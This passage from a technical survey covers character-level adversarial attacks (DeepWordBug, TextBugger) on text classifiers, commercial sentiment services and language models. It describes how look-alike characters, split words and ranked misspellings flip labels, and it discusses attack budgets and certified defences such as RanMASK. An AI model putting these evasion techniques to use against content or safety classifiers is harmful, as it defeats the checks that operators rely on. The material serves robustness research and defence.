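| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
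| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

On Amazon's service, changing 1.2% of the words means changing between two and three words in an average review. In one published example, a reviewer called a Jodie Foster film terrible and its script weak. TextBugger put look-alike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible" and split "weak" into "wea k". Amazon's label changed from negative with 100% confidence to positive with 89% confidence.

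Some of the successes may be smaller changes than a switch from negative to positive, because ParallelDots also had a "neutral" label and the published algorithm counts any new label as a success.

TextBugger did better than DeepWordBug on the short extracts too, with success rates of 66 to 99% compared with 37 to 77%. Li and colleagues say TextBugger makes fewer changes because it picks the most damaging misspelling, whereas DeepWordBug picks one at random. This probably also helps explain its higher success rates, but the attacks differ in other ways. TextBugger can split and replace words, and it stops at the first success, which the original DeepWordBug does not. Li and colleagues didn't test these features one at a time, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

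TextBugger was also faster than DeepWordBug. On Amazon's service, TextBugger took 4.6 seconds to attack an IMDB review, compared with 44 seconds for DeepWordBug, and across the ten targets it was about 5 to 15 times as fast. The advantage was smaller for most targets on the short extracts. The sentence ranking would explain this, since a one-sentence text has no other sentences to skip.

An attacker who had used up the free queries could still send texts prepared on another model. Li and colleagues submitted IMDB reviews they had altered to fool their own three classifiers to Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and fastText. Between 14.5% and 31.4% of these reviews also fooled the new target. Direct attacks on the same five targets succeeded on 70 to 100% of the reviews.

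These results describe the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which replied that they would fix it in their next versions.

### Which changes did the damage

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) report in *TextBugger*, the slides for their conference talk, that the attack used word replacement and deletion less than its other changes. On IMDB, inserted spaces were the most common change against Microsoft and Amazon, and look-alike characters were the most common against IBM and fastText.

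According to Li and colleagues, large sets of word vectors come from web text, which is full of typing errors, so a common misspelling may have its own vector, close to that of the correct word. Few people type a look-alike such as "fo0lish", so a classifier is more likely to treat it as unknown. TextBugger rarely uses a replacement word, because the word has to be close in meaning to the original and still change the score more than any misspelling does.

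Some of TextBugger's word replacements barely changed the word. In one review that fooled the CNN, it changed "no" to "No", which counted as a new word because the word vectors distinguish capital letters. The label changed from negative with 99.8% confidence to positive with 81% only after five other changes, including "literaly" and "clichs". A classifier that converts all text to lower case would be unaffected by the capital letter.

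A high success rate for TextBugger against an undefended classifier therefore mostly shows that the classifier is vulnerable to misspellings and split words. Replacement words become more useful to the attacker when a spelling checker corrects the text before classification, since the checker that Li and colleagues tried corrected fewer than 10% of them.

Splitting a word also changes the number of words in the text, which DeepWordBug did not test on word-level models. Changing "weak" to "wea k" turns one word into two and moves every later word along by one position. The Hamming distance between the original and the altered text is then undefined, and a limit on the number of replaced words doesn't obviously cover the change.

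### The version in TextAttack

Later papers often run TextBugger from the TextAttack library, which changes the algorithm in several places. TextAttack skips the sentence ranking and ranks all the words in the text by deleting them one at a time, which takes about 215 queries on an average IMDB review. It doesn't change very common words, and it doesn't limit inserted spaces to short words.

TextAttack keeps the similarity threshold of 0.8 but uses it as a filter, removing candidates that fall below it before choosing among the rest. In the earlier example, where "aw ful" had a similarity of 0.79, the library version would discard it and use "awfl", whereas the original would stop. The library version should therefore stop early less often on short texts.

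By default, TextAttack also measures similarity by the angle itself instead of its cosine:

S = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π

A score of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, whose cosine is 0.81. The original limit, a cosine of 0.8, corresponds to almost 37 degrees, so the two thresholds are nearly the same.

TextAttack takes its replacement words from counter-fitted vectors instead of GloVe. Researchers adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, which addresses the problem of "worst" and "better" more directly. The library bases its look-alike characters on a 2021 paper about changes that readers can't see. Its recipe doesn't replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard.

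The library's DeepWordBug already picks the best of its misspellings by querying the classifier, so the two attacks don't differ in that respect. TextBugger still adds split words, replacement words and a minimum similarity to the original text.

### More recent targets

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran the library version with its default settings on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. They attacked undefended versions of BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The last column is calculated from the other two.

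| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under TextBugger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 28.1% | 69% |
| RoBERTa | 93.8% | 31.5% | 66% |
| DeBERTa | 95.2% | 39.7% | 58% |

The newer models held up somewhat better, but all three still mislabeled most of the altered sentences. TextBugger's figure for BERT is also lower than the 81.3% that Morris and colleagues reported for the library's DeepWordBug against BERT on SST-2, so the 2018 ranking of the two attacks may not hold for these versions. The two groups trained separate copies of BERT, but TextBugger's similarity limit could still account for some of the difference. DeepWordBug limits only edit distance, and it allows 30 edits, which is a lot for a 20-word sentence.

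A cap on queries can also reverse the order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, gave both attacks 100 queries per text. Against BERT, TextBugger succeeded on 45.9% of short film reviews and DeepWordBug on 37.8%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, TextBugger succeeded on 13.6% and DeepWordBug on 16.5%, and DeepWordBug also did better there against an LSTM and a CNN. TextBugger may do worse on the longer reviews because it tests more candidates for each word and so runs out of queries sooner. The paper's Yelp results appear to contain a copying error, because TextBugger's three success rates there are the same as those on the short film reviews in a different order.

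Liu and colleagues also tried TextBugger on current sentiment services, using 100 Yelp reviews and the same cap. It succeeded on 56.5% of the reviews that Alibaba's service had labelled correctly and 17.5% of those that Google's had. Google's figure was 70.1% in 2018, but that test used different reviews and apparently had no such cap, so the drop doesn't show that the service has become more robust. Their own attack, which prepares its texts on substitute models, fooled Google's service on 75.3% of the reviews with at most ten queries each.

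## What a misspelling does to models that read word fragments

DeepWordBug and TextBugger date from 2018, when many classifiers had a fixed dictionary and replaced a misspelled word with an "unknown" token. BERT and today's large language models instead split an unfamiliar word into fragments from their vocabulary. They can therefore still use part of a misspelled word, and the attacks succeed only if the model fails to recover the rest.

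### How a typo changes the fragments

Subword tokenization divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common way to build the list is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The splits depend on frequency rather than meaning. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, may split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness".

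One wrong letter can stop a frequent word from matching its token. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the tokenizer encodes "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", which are both common but unrelated to age. A misspelling can also produce a rare fragment. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is one token, while "asssembly" can become "ass" and "sembly". A model may have learned little about "sembly" because it is so rare.

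Inserted spaces have a similar effect. Tokenizers generally don't merge letters across a space, so TextBugger's "wea k" can't produce the token "weak". Even an extra space between two passages can change the tokens considerably, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*.

Subword tokenization affects both steps of DeepWordBug. A dictionary model treated "nevre", "nexer" and "nver" as the same input, so the choice of edit hardly mattered. A subword tokenizer will probably split each one differently, and some splits may do more damage than others. Trying all four edits, as the TextAttack version does, should therefore help more than it would have in 2018. The word ranking becomes less exact, because replacing a word with a placeholder measures the effect of losing it completely, which overstates the effect of a misspelling that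 the model can partly read.

*TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to one-character errors, because the error breaks a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. Tokenizers with smaller units split the misspelled word more like the correct spelling.

Splitting a word into unusual fragments does little harm if the letters are correct. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 2 to 4 percentage points on two Chinese benchmarks when the text was split into single characters.

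### How well models recover the word

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled a random 10% of the words in several benchmarks. They changed each chosen word once, either replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They didn't search for the most damaging words, so the results show the effect of ordinary typing errors rather than of an attack.

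The table gives accuracy on two of the benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about passages, so it is the closest to text classification. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, wrong key | BoolQ, swap | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, wrong key | GSM8K, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
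| GPT-4o | 90% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 88% | 77% | 87% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 89% | 70% | 86% | 96% | 87% | 73% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from only 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, GPT-5.4 did no better on BoolQ with reasoning turned on, and it did worse with wrong-key errors.

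Some of the loss in mathematics comes from changed numbers rather than from word fragments. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, so a model that solves the new problem correctly still counts as wrong. Among GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved, swaps caused a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. The BoolQ results are therefore a better guide to how typos affect a classifier.

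Zhu and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Fragments of misspelled words often received a disproportionately large share of it. In one problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, the fragments took 67% of the attention in the layers examined, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14. But reducing the attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the fragments to reconstruct the intended words.

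Their evidence that the fragments themselves cause the errors is mixed. Across 4,160 answers that were correct on clean text, the degree of fragmentation predicted new errors better than the other three measures they tried. But in a direct comparison on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with wrong-key errors, only slightly below the 66.2% it scored when harmless extra words made the prompt equally long. With swapped letters it scored 68.2%, almost the same as on clean text, although swaps at the same rate had lowered its score to 42.0% in the main test. It is unclear why the two results differ so much.

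### Misspelling the instruction

A language model can classify a text without special training if the prompt contains an instruction, such as to label a review "positive" or "negative", followed by the text. An attack can change the instruction or the text. Someone posting a review controls only the text, since whoever runs the classifier usually writes the instruction. Attacks on the instruction therefore mostly measure how much a badly written prompt would lower accuracy. One change to the instruction affects how every text is classified, whereas DeepWordBug and TextBugger normally search for separate changes to each text.

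In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) used DeepWordBug and the synonym attack TextFooler to alter task instructions. They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 Large on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is favourable (SST-2). Each task had six instructions. The attacks could not alter very common words or the names of the labels. At each step, the search kept the change that lowered accuracy most. It had no target drop in accuracy and stopped only when it ran out of queries or permitted changes.

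Agrawal and colleagues report the performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (correct labels with the altered instruction / correct labels with the original)

The average drop rate was 7.7% for DeepWordBug and 17.4% for TextFooler. Mean accuracy with clean instructions was 80.1%, so these rates correspond to roughly 74% and 66% after the attack. Llama 3 was much more sensitive than Flan-T5, with drop rates across both attacks of 19.2% and 5.9%, respectively.

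They then tried several ways to limit the damage:

| Countermeasure | Drop rate, DeepWordBug | Drop rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model repairs the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The model repairs it up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, after training on about 2,900 repaired examples | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over five rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
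| Training the model to process altered instructions like the originals | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing important words with more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% |

A single repair removed about four-fifths of DeepWordBug's effect but only a quarter of TextFooler's. Misspellings leave most of a word in place, but TextFooler replaces whole words, which can remove the meaning altogether. In one altered instruction that Agrawal and colleagues gave the model as a repair example, "the given pair of sentences" had become "the made coupling of condemns". A person might not be able to follow that either, so TextFooler's larger effect may not reflect a weakness of the model.

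Correcting typos is riskier in the text than in the instruction. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct misspelled prompts before answering them. This recovered half of the accuracy lost to wrong-key errors on GSM8K, but on BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Instructions are safer to correct because they are short and predictable, and Agrawal and colleagues also supplied three worked examples and a list of words to leave alone.

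### Misspelling the text

DeepWordBug and TextBugger need a confidence score, which a chat model may not provide. One solution is to prepare the altered texts on a substitute model that gives scores, as in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a paper on evading misinformation detectors. Another is to ask the model how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Obadinma and Zhu adapted TextBugger to answers such as "A, 80%". Their version ranks each word by how far the stated percentage falls without it. They used it on question answering to lower the stated confidence rather than to cause a wrong answer.

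*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on texts altered to attack a substitute model, a classifier based on ModernBERT, which is a newer model of BERT's type. The task was to choose which of two long answers to a question people had preferred, in effect a two-label classification task. The alterations were made with TextAttack's versions of DeepWordBug and TextFooler. DeepWordBug changed the ModernBERT classifier's choice in 25% of cases and TextFooler in 15.6%.

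GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts was 69.4%. It fell to about 62% on DeepWordBug's texts, a relative drop of 10.7%, and to just under 68% on TextFooler's, a relative drop of 2.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so DeepWordBug removed more than a third of GPT-4o's advantage over chance without querying it. An attack guided by GPT-4o's own responses would probably do more damage. The paper concludes that such models are more vulnerable to misspellings than to synonyms, but DeepWordBug had also been more successful against ModernBERT, so its texts may simply have contained more damaging changes.

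In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks directly on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, using TextAttack's default settings. They tested the model only with defences that take a majority vote over altered copies of the text. With the strongest defence, clean accuracy was 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News. TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of the SST-2 texts and 29.8% of the AG News texts, which implies robust accuracies of about 53% and 59%. DeepWordBug succeeded on 31.2% and 26.9%, which implies about 63% and 62%. They report no results for an undefended Vicuna, so we can't tell how much the defences helped.

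*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used DeepWordBug on language models that review scientific papers. People comparing long articles often failed to identify the altered one, but once they knew about the attack and read carefully, they located the changes with 96% accuracy.

### Newer models have mostly faced random typos

Most recent tests of language models as classifiers use random errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos at a rate of 20% changed 16% of the decisions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% of those of a model with 9 billion. For the smaller model, the effect also depended on the text. The same typos changed at most 3% of its decisions on medical triage cases, which contain several clues to the right answer, but 28% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where small differences in wording decide the label.

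Size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The successor lost 1.3 points, though that figure comes from one random set of typos in 500 requests.

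*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, lost about as much accuracy as open models did.

Random typos are a poor substitute for an attack, because in the 2018 experiments they did far less damage than the misspellings DeepWordBug chose. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack, which has a language model make small changes such as typos and synonyms, on classifiers built from GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any dataset. This doesn't show how well DeepWordBug would do against those classifiers, because PromptAttack doesn't rank words by the target's confidence. The same paper also used language models to analyse the reasons for each label and rewrite the text accordingly, which succeeded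 on 47 to 97% of the texts against GPT-4o.

There appear to be no direct tests of DeepWordBug or TextBugger on undefended models from 2026. Even new attacks are often tested on small language models. The two that Liang and colleagues used in 2026 have 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. BERT's scores can't replace the missing tests, because newer models differ from BERT in tokenizer, size and training, and they also differ widely from one another. Among the 28 open models that were reasonably accurate at sorting assistant requests, random typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 26 points.

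## How the budget is set, and where ten percent comes from

The earlier sections report attacks run under very different budgets. DeepWordBug could make thirty character edits per text, TextBugger had to keep a similarity score above 0.8, and papers on defenses often let either attack change at most ten percent of the words. The same limit can be strict on one dataset and have almost no effect on another.

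### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Edit distance from the original text | 30 (DeepWordBug) |
| Share of words | Changed words divided by the length of the text | 10% or 30% |
| Sentence similarity | A neural network's score for how close two texts are in meaning | At least 0.8 (TextBugger) |
| Candidates per word | Alternatives the attack may try for each word | 5 near words (TextBugger) |
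| Queries | Runs of the classifier per text | 50 or 100 in two 2026 comparisons |

Limits on edits, words and similarity restrict the altered text, while limits on candidates and queries restrict only the search for it. When an attack runs out of queries, a text that fools the classifier may still exist, and an attacker with more queries could find it. A low query cap therefore raises robust accuracy without making the classifier safer.

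Query caps also limit attacks more on long texts. With a cap of 100 queries, an attack runs out before it has ranked all the words of an average IMDB review, but on a 20-word SST-2 sentence it has about 80 queries left for trying changes.

A similarity threshold of 0.8 allows more words to be changed as the text gets longer. When Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against IBM's and Microsoft's services, it changed more words in longer texts, but the similarity did not fall, because longer texts also contain more unchanged material.

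### Thirty edits and ten percent on real texts

Thirty edits can misspell thirty words if each word gets one edit. The table converts this budget using average text lengths, which come from the defence literature for SST-2 and IMDB and from Gao and colleagues for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Share of words thirty edits can reach | Ten percent of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
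| SST-2 | 20 | All | 2.0 |
| AG News | 40.6 | 74% | 4.1 |
| DBPedia | 54.5 | 55% | 5.4 |
| Amazon reviews, two labels | 82.6 | 36% | 8.3 |
| Yelp reviews, two labels | 129.5 | 23% | 13.0 |
| Enron emails | 190.0 | 16% | 19.0 |
| IMDB | 208 | 14% | 20.8 |

On AG News, a limit of thirty edits lets an attack change seven times as many words as a limit of ten percent of the words. The two limits allow the same number of changed words in a 300-word text, and the ten percent limit allows more in longer texts. Swapping two letters counts as two edits, so a version of DeepWordBug that only swaps letters can change up to 15 words, or 37% of an average AG News item.

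Gao and colleagues point out that the number of words changed is much smaller than the average length of their texts. Their example is the Enron emails, where the attack changed 16% of the words. But Enron has the longest texts of their eight datasets, so this example understates how large the budget is relative to text length on the others.

For the character-level classifier, thirty edits would be 5% of the average AG News item, which Gao and colleagues list as 603 characters long. That would mean almost 15 characters per word, so 603 is probably too high and the true share is probably more than 5%.

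The choice of limit can change which dataset looks hardest to attack. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, ran attacks from the TextAttack library against RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Without a defence, its robust accuracy was:

| Dataset | Under DeepWordBug | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17.0% | 5.4% |
| AG News | 33.0% | 15.8% |
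| IMDB | 48.5% | 0.5% |

IMDB was the hardest dataset for DeepWordBug and the easiest for TextFooler. Zeng and colleagues mention no limit on the share of words an attack may change. If they kept the library's default limit of thirty character edits, DeepWordBug could misspell every word of most SST-2 sentences but only about 12% of the words in the average IMDB review, which they count at 255 words. TextFooler replaces whole words and has no limit on character edits. The edit limit may not fully explain the difference, since DeepWordBug succeeded on 80.9% of IMDB reviews in the earlier test against BERT.

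### Rounding

Ten percent of a 19-word sentence is 1.9 words, so the attack may change either one word or two, depending on how the software rounds. TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints*, the module that adds such a limit to an attack, rounds up. Zeng and colleagues sorted the test texts by length, and their counts show how many changes this allows:

| Length of the text | Changes allowed at 10%, rounded up | Share of SST-2 test sentences | Share of AG News test items |
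|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 words | 1 | 19.3% | None |
| 11–20 words | 2 | 38.5% | 2.6% |
| 21–30 words | 3 | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| 31–40 words | 4 | 9.9% | 41.1% |
| 41 words or more | 5 or more | 1.5% | 42.3% |

Rounding the ten percent budget down allows one change fewer than rounding up, unless the sentence length is a multiple of ten. An attack could then change nothing in a sentence of nine words or fewer, so the classifier's robust accuracy on such sentences would equal its clean accuracy. Rounding up can exceed ten percent, since it allows two changes in an 11-word sentence, which is 18% of its words.

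Rounding also affects comparisons between measured and certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines its guarantee as covering up to d × L changed words, where d is the share of words changed and L is the number of words in the text. At ten percent, the limit for a 19-word sentence is 1.9, so the guarantee covers one changed word, while an attack limited by TextAttack's module could change two.

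### Where ten percent comes from

The TextBugger experiments of 2018 were an early use of the 10% figure, as a setting for the competing attacks. Li and colleagues let a baseline that picks words at random change 10% of them, and their results list 10% for DeepWordBug on every target. They don't explain the choice. It allowed DeepWordBug to change far fewer words in short texts than its original tests had. Ten percent of a 32-word film review extract is about three words, whereas the thirty edits allowed in the original tests could have changed nearly all of them.

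TextBugger had no limit on the share of words it could change. Its percentages are averages that Li and colleagues measured afterwards, and most are between 1% and 11%. The exception was an attack on an offensive-language detector from the company Aylien, using Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity. The comments averaged 55 words, and TextBugger changed 32% of the words, or about 18 per comment. It succeeded on 68.4% of the comments. A ten percent limit would have ruled out many of those successes.

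The figure became an explicit limit in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues (not the TextBugger group). Earlier papers on defences had used different synonym lists, query limits and shares of words, so it was unclear whether a high score came from a good defence or a weak attack. The benchmark applied four limits to every attack:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
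|---|---|---|
| Share of words | 30% | 10% |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 |
| Queries | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |

Li and colleagues note that most existing attacks set no limit on the share of words they change, and sometimes change every word in a sentence. They argue for a limit because changing too many words makes the text less similar to the original, and because defences can hardly be expected to withstand an attack that may rewrite everything.

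To choose the limits, they ran five attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger, against an undefended BERT and varied one limit at a time. On AG News, they held the share of words an attack could change at 30% and increased the number of candidates per word. BERT's accuracy fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and hardly at all beyond 50 candidates, so they chose 50. A longer list would also have included more words that aren't synonyms. They chose the share of words the same way, at the point where each dataset's curve flattened.

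Li and colleagues consider the lower percentage for IMDB reasonable because its reviews are much longer. The IMDB limit still allows more changed words per text than the AG News limit.

They took the similarity threshold of 0.84 from earlier work on TextFooler and describe it as a cosine. But they built their attacks on TextAttack, where 0.84 corresponds by default to a cosine of about 0.88, which is a noticeably stricter limit.

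The query cap is 50 times the number of words in the text, which is enough to try 50 candidates for every word because these attacks change each word at most once. That is about 2,200 queries for an AG News item and 10,400 for an IMDB review. The attacks used far fewer against undefended BERT, averaging 317 to 339 queries on AG News and 412 to 488 on IMDB. Even against the defence that required the most queries, they averaged 2,372 on IMDB, less than a quarter of the cap. The cap mainly affected slower search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which did poorly under it in preliminary tests.

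A flat curve shows that further changes no longer help these attacks against an undefended BERT. It doesn't show how many changes a reader would accept, or that the attacks would have stopped improving against a defended classifier, which may take more changes to fool. If the curve for a defended classifier is still falling at ten percent, the reported accuracy depends heavily on the choice of that limit.

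Zhang and colleagues adopted the ten percent limit to test a defence based on randomized smoothing. They let DeepWordBug and TextBugger change at most 10% of the words in SST-2 and AG News, with Alpaca, an open language model, as the base classifier. The benchmark's procedure gave a limit of 30% for AG News and did not include SST-2, so it doesn't support using 10% for either dataset.

Their description of the attacks doesn't explain the ten percent figure. It may have been chosen because guarantees that a label will survive word changes rarely extended much further. Zeng and colleagues could guarantee the labels of at least half the AG News items against changes to five words, or 11% to 12% of the text. On SST-2 they could do this for at most two words, or 8% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues calculated certified accuracy for limits from 1% to 10%, so a ten percent attack matches the top of that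 range.

### The defaults in TextAttack

A paper that runs either attack with TextAttack's default settings is not using a ten percent limit. The code of TextAttack's DeepWordBug and of TextAttack's TextBugger sets these limits:

| Limit | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 30 | None |
| Share of words | None | None |
| Sentence similarity | None | At least 0.8 |
| Candidates per word | Four kinds of misspelling | Five near words, plus misspellings and a split |
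| Queries | None | None |
| Words it may change | Each word once, except very common words | Each word once, except very common words |

The ban on changing very common words can rule out several of the five words in a sentence such as "The film is never boring", so even an attack with no limit on the share of words it changes can't change all of them.

The benchmark's version of TextBugger differs from this default in most respects. It could try 50 near words instead of five, which makes the attack stronger, but it had a higher similarity threshold and a limit on the share of words it could change. The benchmark's version of DeepWordBug generated up to 50 typos per word, but Li and colleagues used it only to choose the limits, not in the main comparison. Tests in two papers can therefore be quite different even when they use the same attack from the same library.

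Researchers can add further limits. An example command in TextAttack's documentation combines a maximum edit distance of 12 with a limit of 75% of the words. Another TextAttack constraint limits the percentage of words changed but always allows a minimum number of changes, because a percentage "might not make sense for very short text", according to the documentation. In the example given there, a 20-word text has a ten percent limit and a minimum of four, so TextAttack allows four changes, or 20% of the words. "At most ten percent" is therefore incomplete unless the paper also states the minimum and the rounding.

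### What a share of words leaves out

The share of words changed doesn't show which words the attack chose, and that choice can decide whether the attack succeeds. Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on Wikipedia comments against three classifiers of their own. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded on 0.5 to 1.4% of the comments. TextBugger changed about the same share, 9.5 to 10.8% on average, and succeeded on 82.5 to 94.8%.

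The budget also doesn't measure how much each word changed. Changing "never" to "nver" counts as one word, and so does changing it to "always". The guarantee Zhang and colleagues calculate covers any replacement, including one that reverses the meaning.

Readers notice some changes more than others. Li and colleagues showed reviews and comments to 297 people and asked them to mark suspicious words. The participants found about 30% of TextBugger's changes. They noticed inserted spaces most often and replacement words least often. The only look-alike character they usually noticed was a zero in place of an "o", and they seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". Changes to ten percent of the words could therefore be obvious in one text and nearly invisible in another.

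Splitting a word also makes the count itself ambiguous. Take the 18-word review from the TextBugger example: "We saw it on Friday. The plot is awful and the jokes are weak. The music was lovely." Suppose the attack changes only "awful", to "aw ful". The review now has 19 words, and the number of changed words depends on the method:

| Method | Words counted as changed |
|---|---|
| Compare the texts position by position | 10 |
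| Count the word insertions, deletions and substitutions between them | 2 |
| Count the pieces that the attack marked as modified | 2 |
| Count the original words missing from the longest sequence the texts share | 1 |

The position-by-position count is so high because "ful" takes the place of "and", "and" takes the place of "the", and so on to the end of the review. TextAttack's code contains three of these methods. TextFlint, another library for testing language models, uses the longest shared sequence.

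TextAttack's module for limiting the share of changed words compares texts position by position. Ten percent of 18 words, rounded up, is two. The space in "aw ful" shifts every later word, so the module would count ten changes and reject it. It would accept a split in the last word, because no later words move. Adding a ten percent limit to the library's TextBugger therefore removes most of its inserted spaces, which were its most common change against Microsoft and Amazon. The classifier would then look more robust than it would under an attack that counts each split as one changed word.

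### Accuracy at every budget

A single robust accuracy figure at ten percent doesn't show whether the classifier failed only at the limit or after the first changed word. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget does. Gao and colleagues did this for DeepWordBug in 2018 and found that five edits were enough to fool the classifiers on many texts. Five edits can change about 12% of the words in an average AG News item. Their main result allowed thirty edits, far more than many of the successful attacks needed.

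Curves also matter for comparing defences, because the order can reverse. Suppose two defended classifiers have these invented robust accuracies:

| Words the attack may change | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 88% |
| 1 | 81% | 72% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |

Researchers who tested only one-word changes would recommend A, and those who tested four-word changes would recommend B. Both recommendations would be right, but for attackers who can change different numbers of words.

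For an attack that changes one word at a time and stops at the first success, the whole curve can come from a single run with a high limit. The researcher records mᵢ, the number of changed words when the label of text i first flips, and treats it as infinite if the attack fails. For n test texts, robust accuracy at a budget of b words is then

A(b) = (number of initially correct texts with mᵢ > b) / n

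A single run can give the accuracy at lower budgets as long as a lower limit would only have stopped the attack earlier, without changing its earlier steps. The original DeepWordBug needs a separate run for each budget because it never checks the label, so a later change can restore the correct one. The attack may also miss a smaller set of changes that would produce the wrong label, so A(b), the accuracy measured with a budget of b changes, can be higher than the accuracy under the best possible attack with that budget.

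Zhang and colleagues plotted certified accuracy at budgets from 1% to 10% but reported accuracy under attack only at 10%. Reporting both at the smaller budgets would have shown whether the gap between them widens as the budget grows.

For short texts, the horizontal axis should show the number of words the attack may change instead of the percentage. If the software rounds up, the attack may change one word of a 20-word SST-2 sentence at every limit from 1% to 5%, and two words at every limit from 6% to 10%. A curve with one point for each percentage from 1 to 10 would therefore represent only two different attacks on that sentence.

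## How random masking yields a guaranteed accuracy

A measured accuracy curve shows how one attack did at each budget, and a better attack could lower it. Zeng and colleagues released RanMASK, a form of randomized smoothing, in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. It hides words at random, usually most of them, and lets a defender calculate how many words any attacker can change without altering the label.

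### Masking and voting

RanMASK makes many copies of a text. In each copy, it keeps k of the text's h words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with the mask token that BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in. As in any smoothed classifier, the base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The defender has to train the base classifier on masked texts, or it would do badly on copies that are mostly masks.

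In an example from the paper, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". RanMASK makes five copies of the changed sentence, each with three words visible. The base classifier labels three of them positive, including "I ___ like ___ movie". It labels "I truly ___ this ___" negative and another copy neutral. RanMASK therefore answers "positive", by three votes out of five.

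The method comes from image recognition. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), by Levine and Feizi, hides pixels instead of words and marks each hidden pixel with a special value. A rival method from the same year replaces pixels with random values, so the classifier can't distinguish them from real pixels, and its guarantees cover considerably fewer pixels.

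### How many votes an attacker can change

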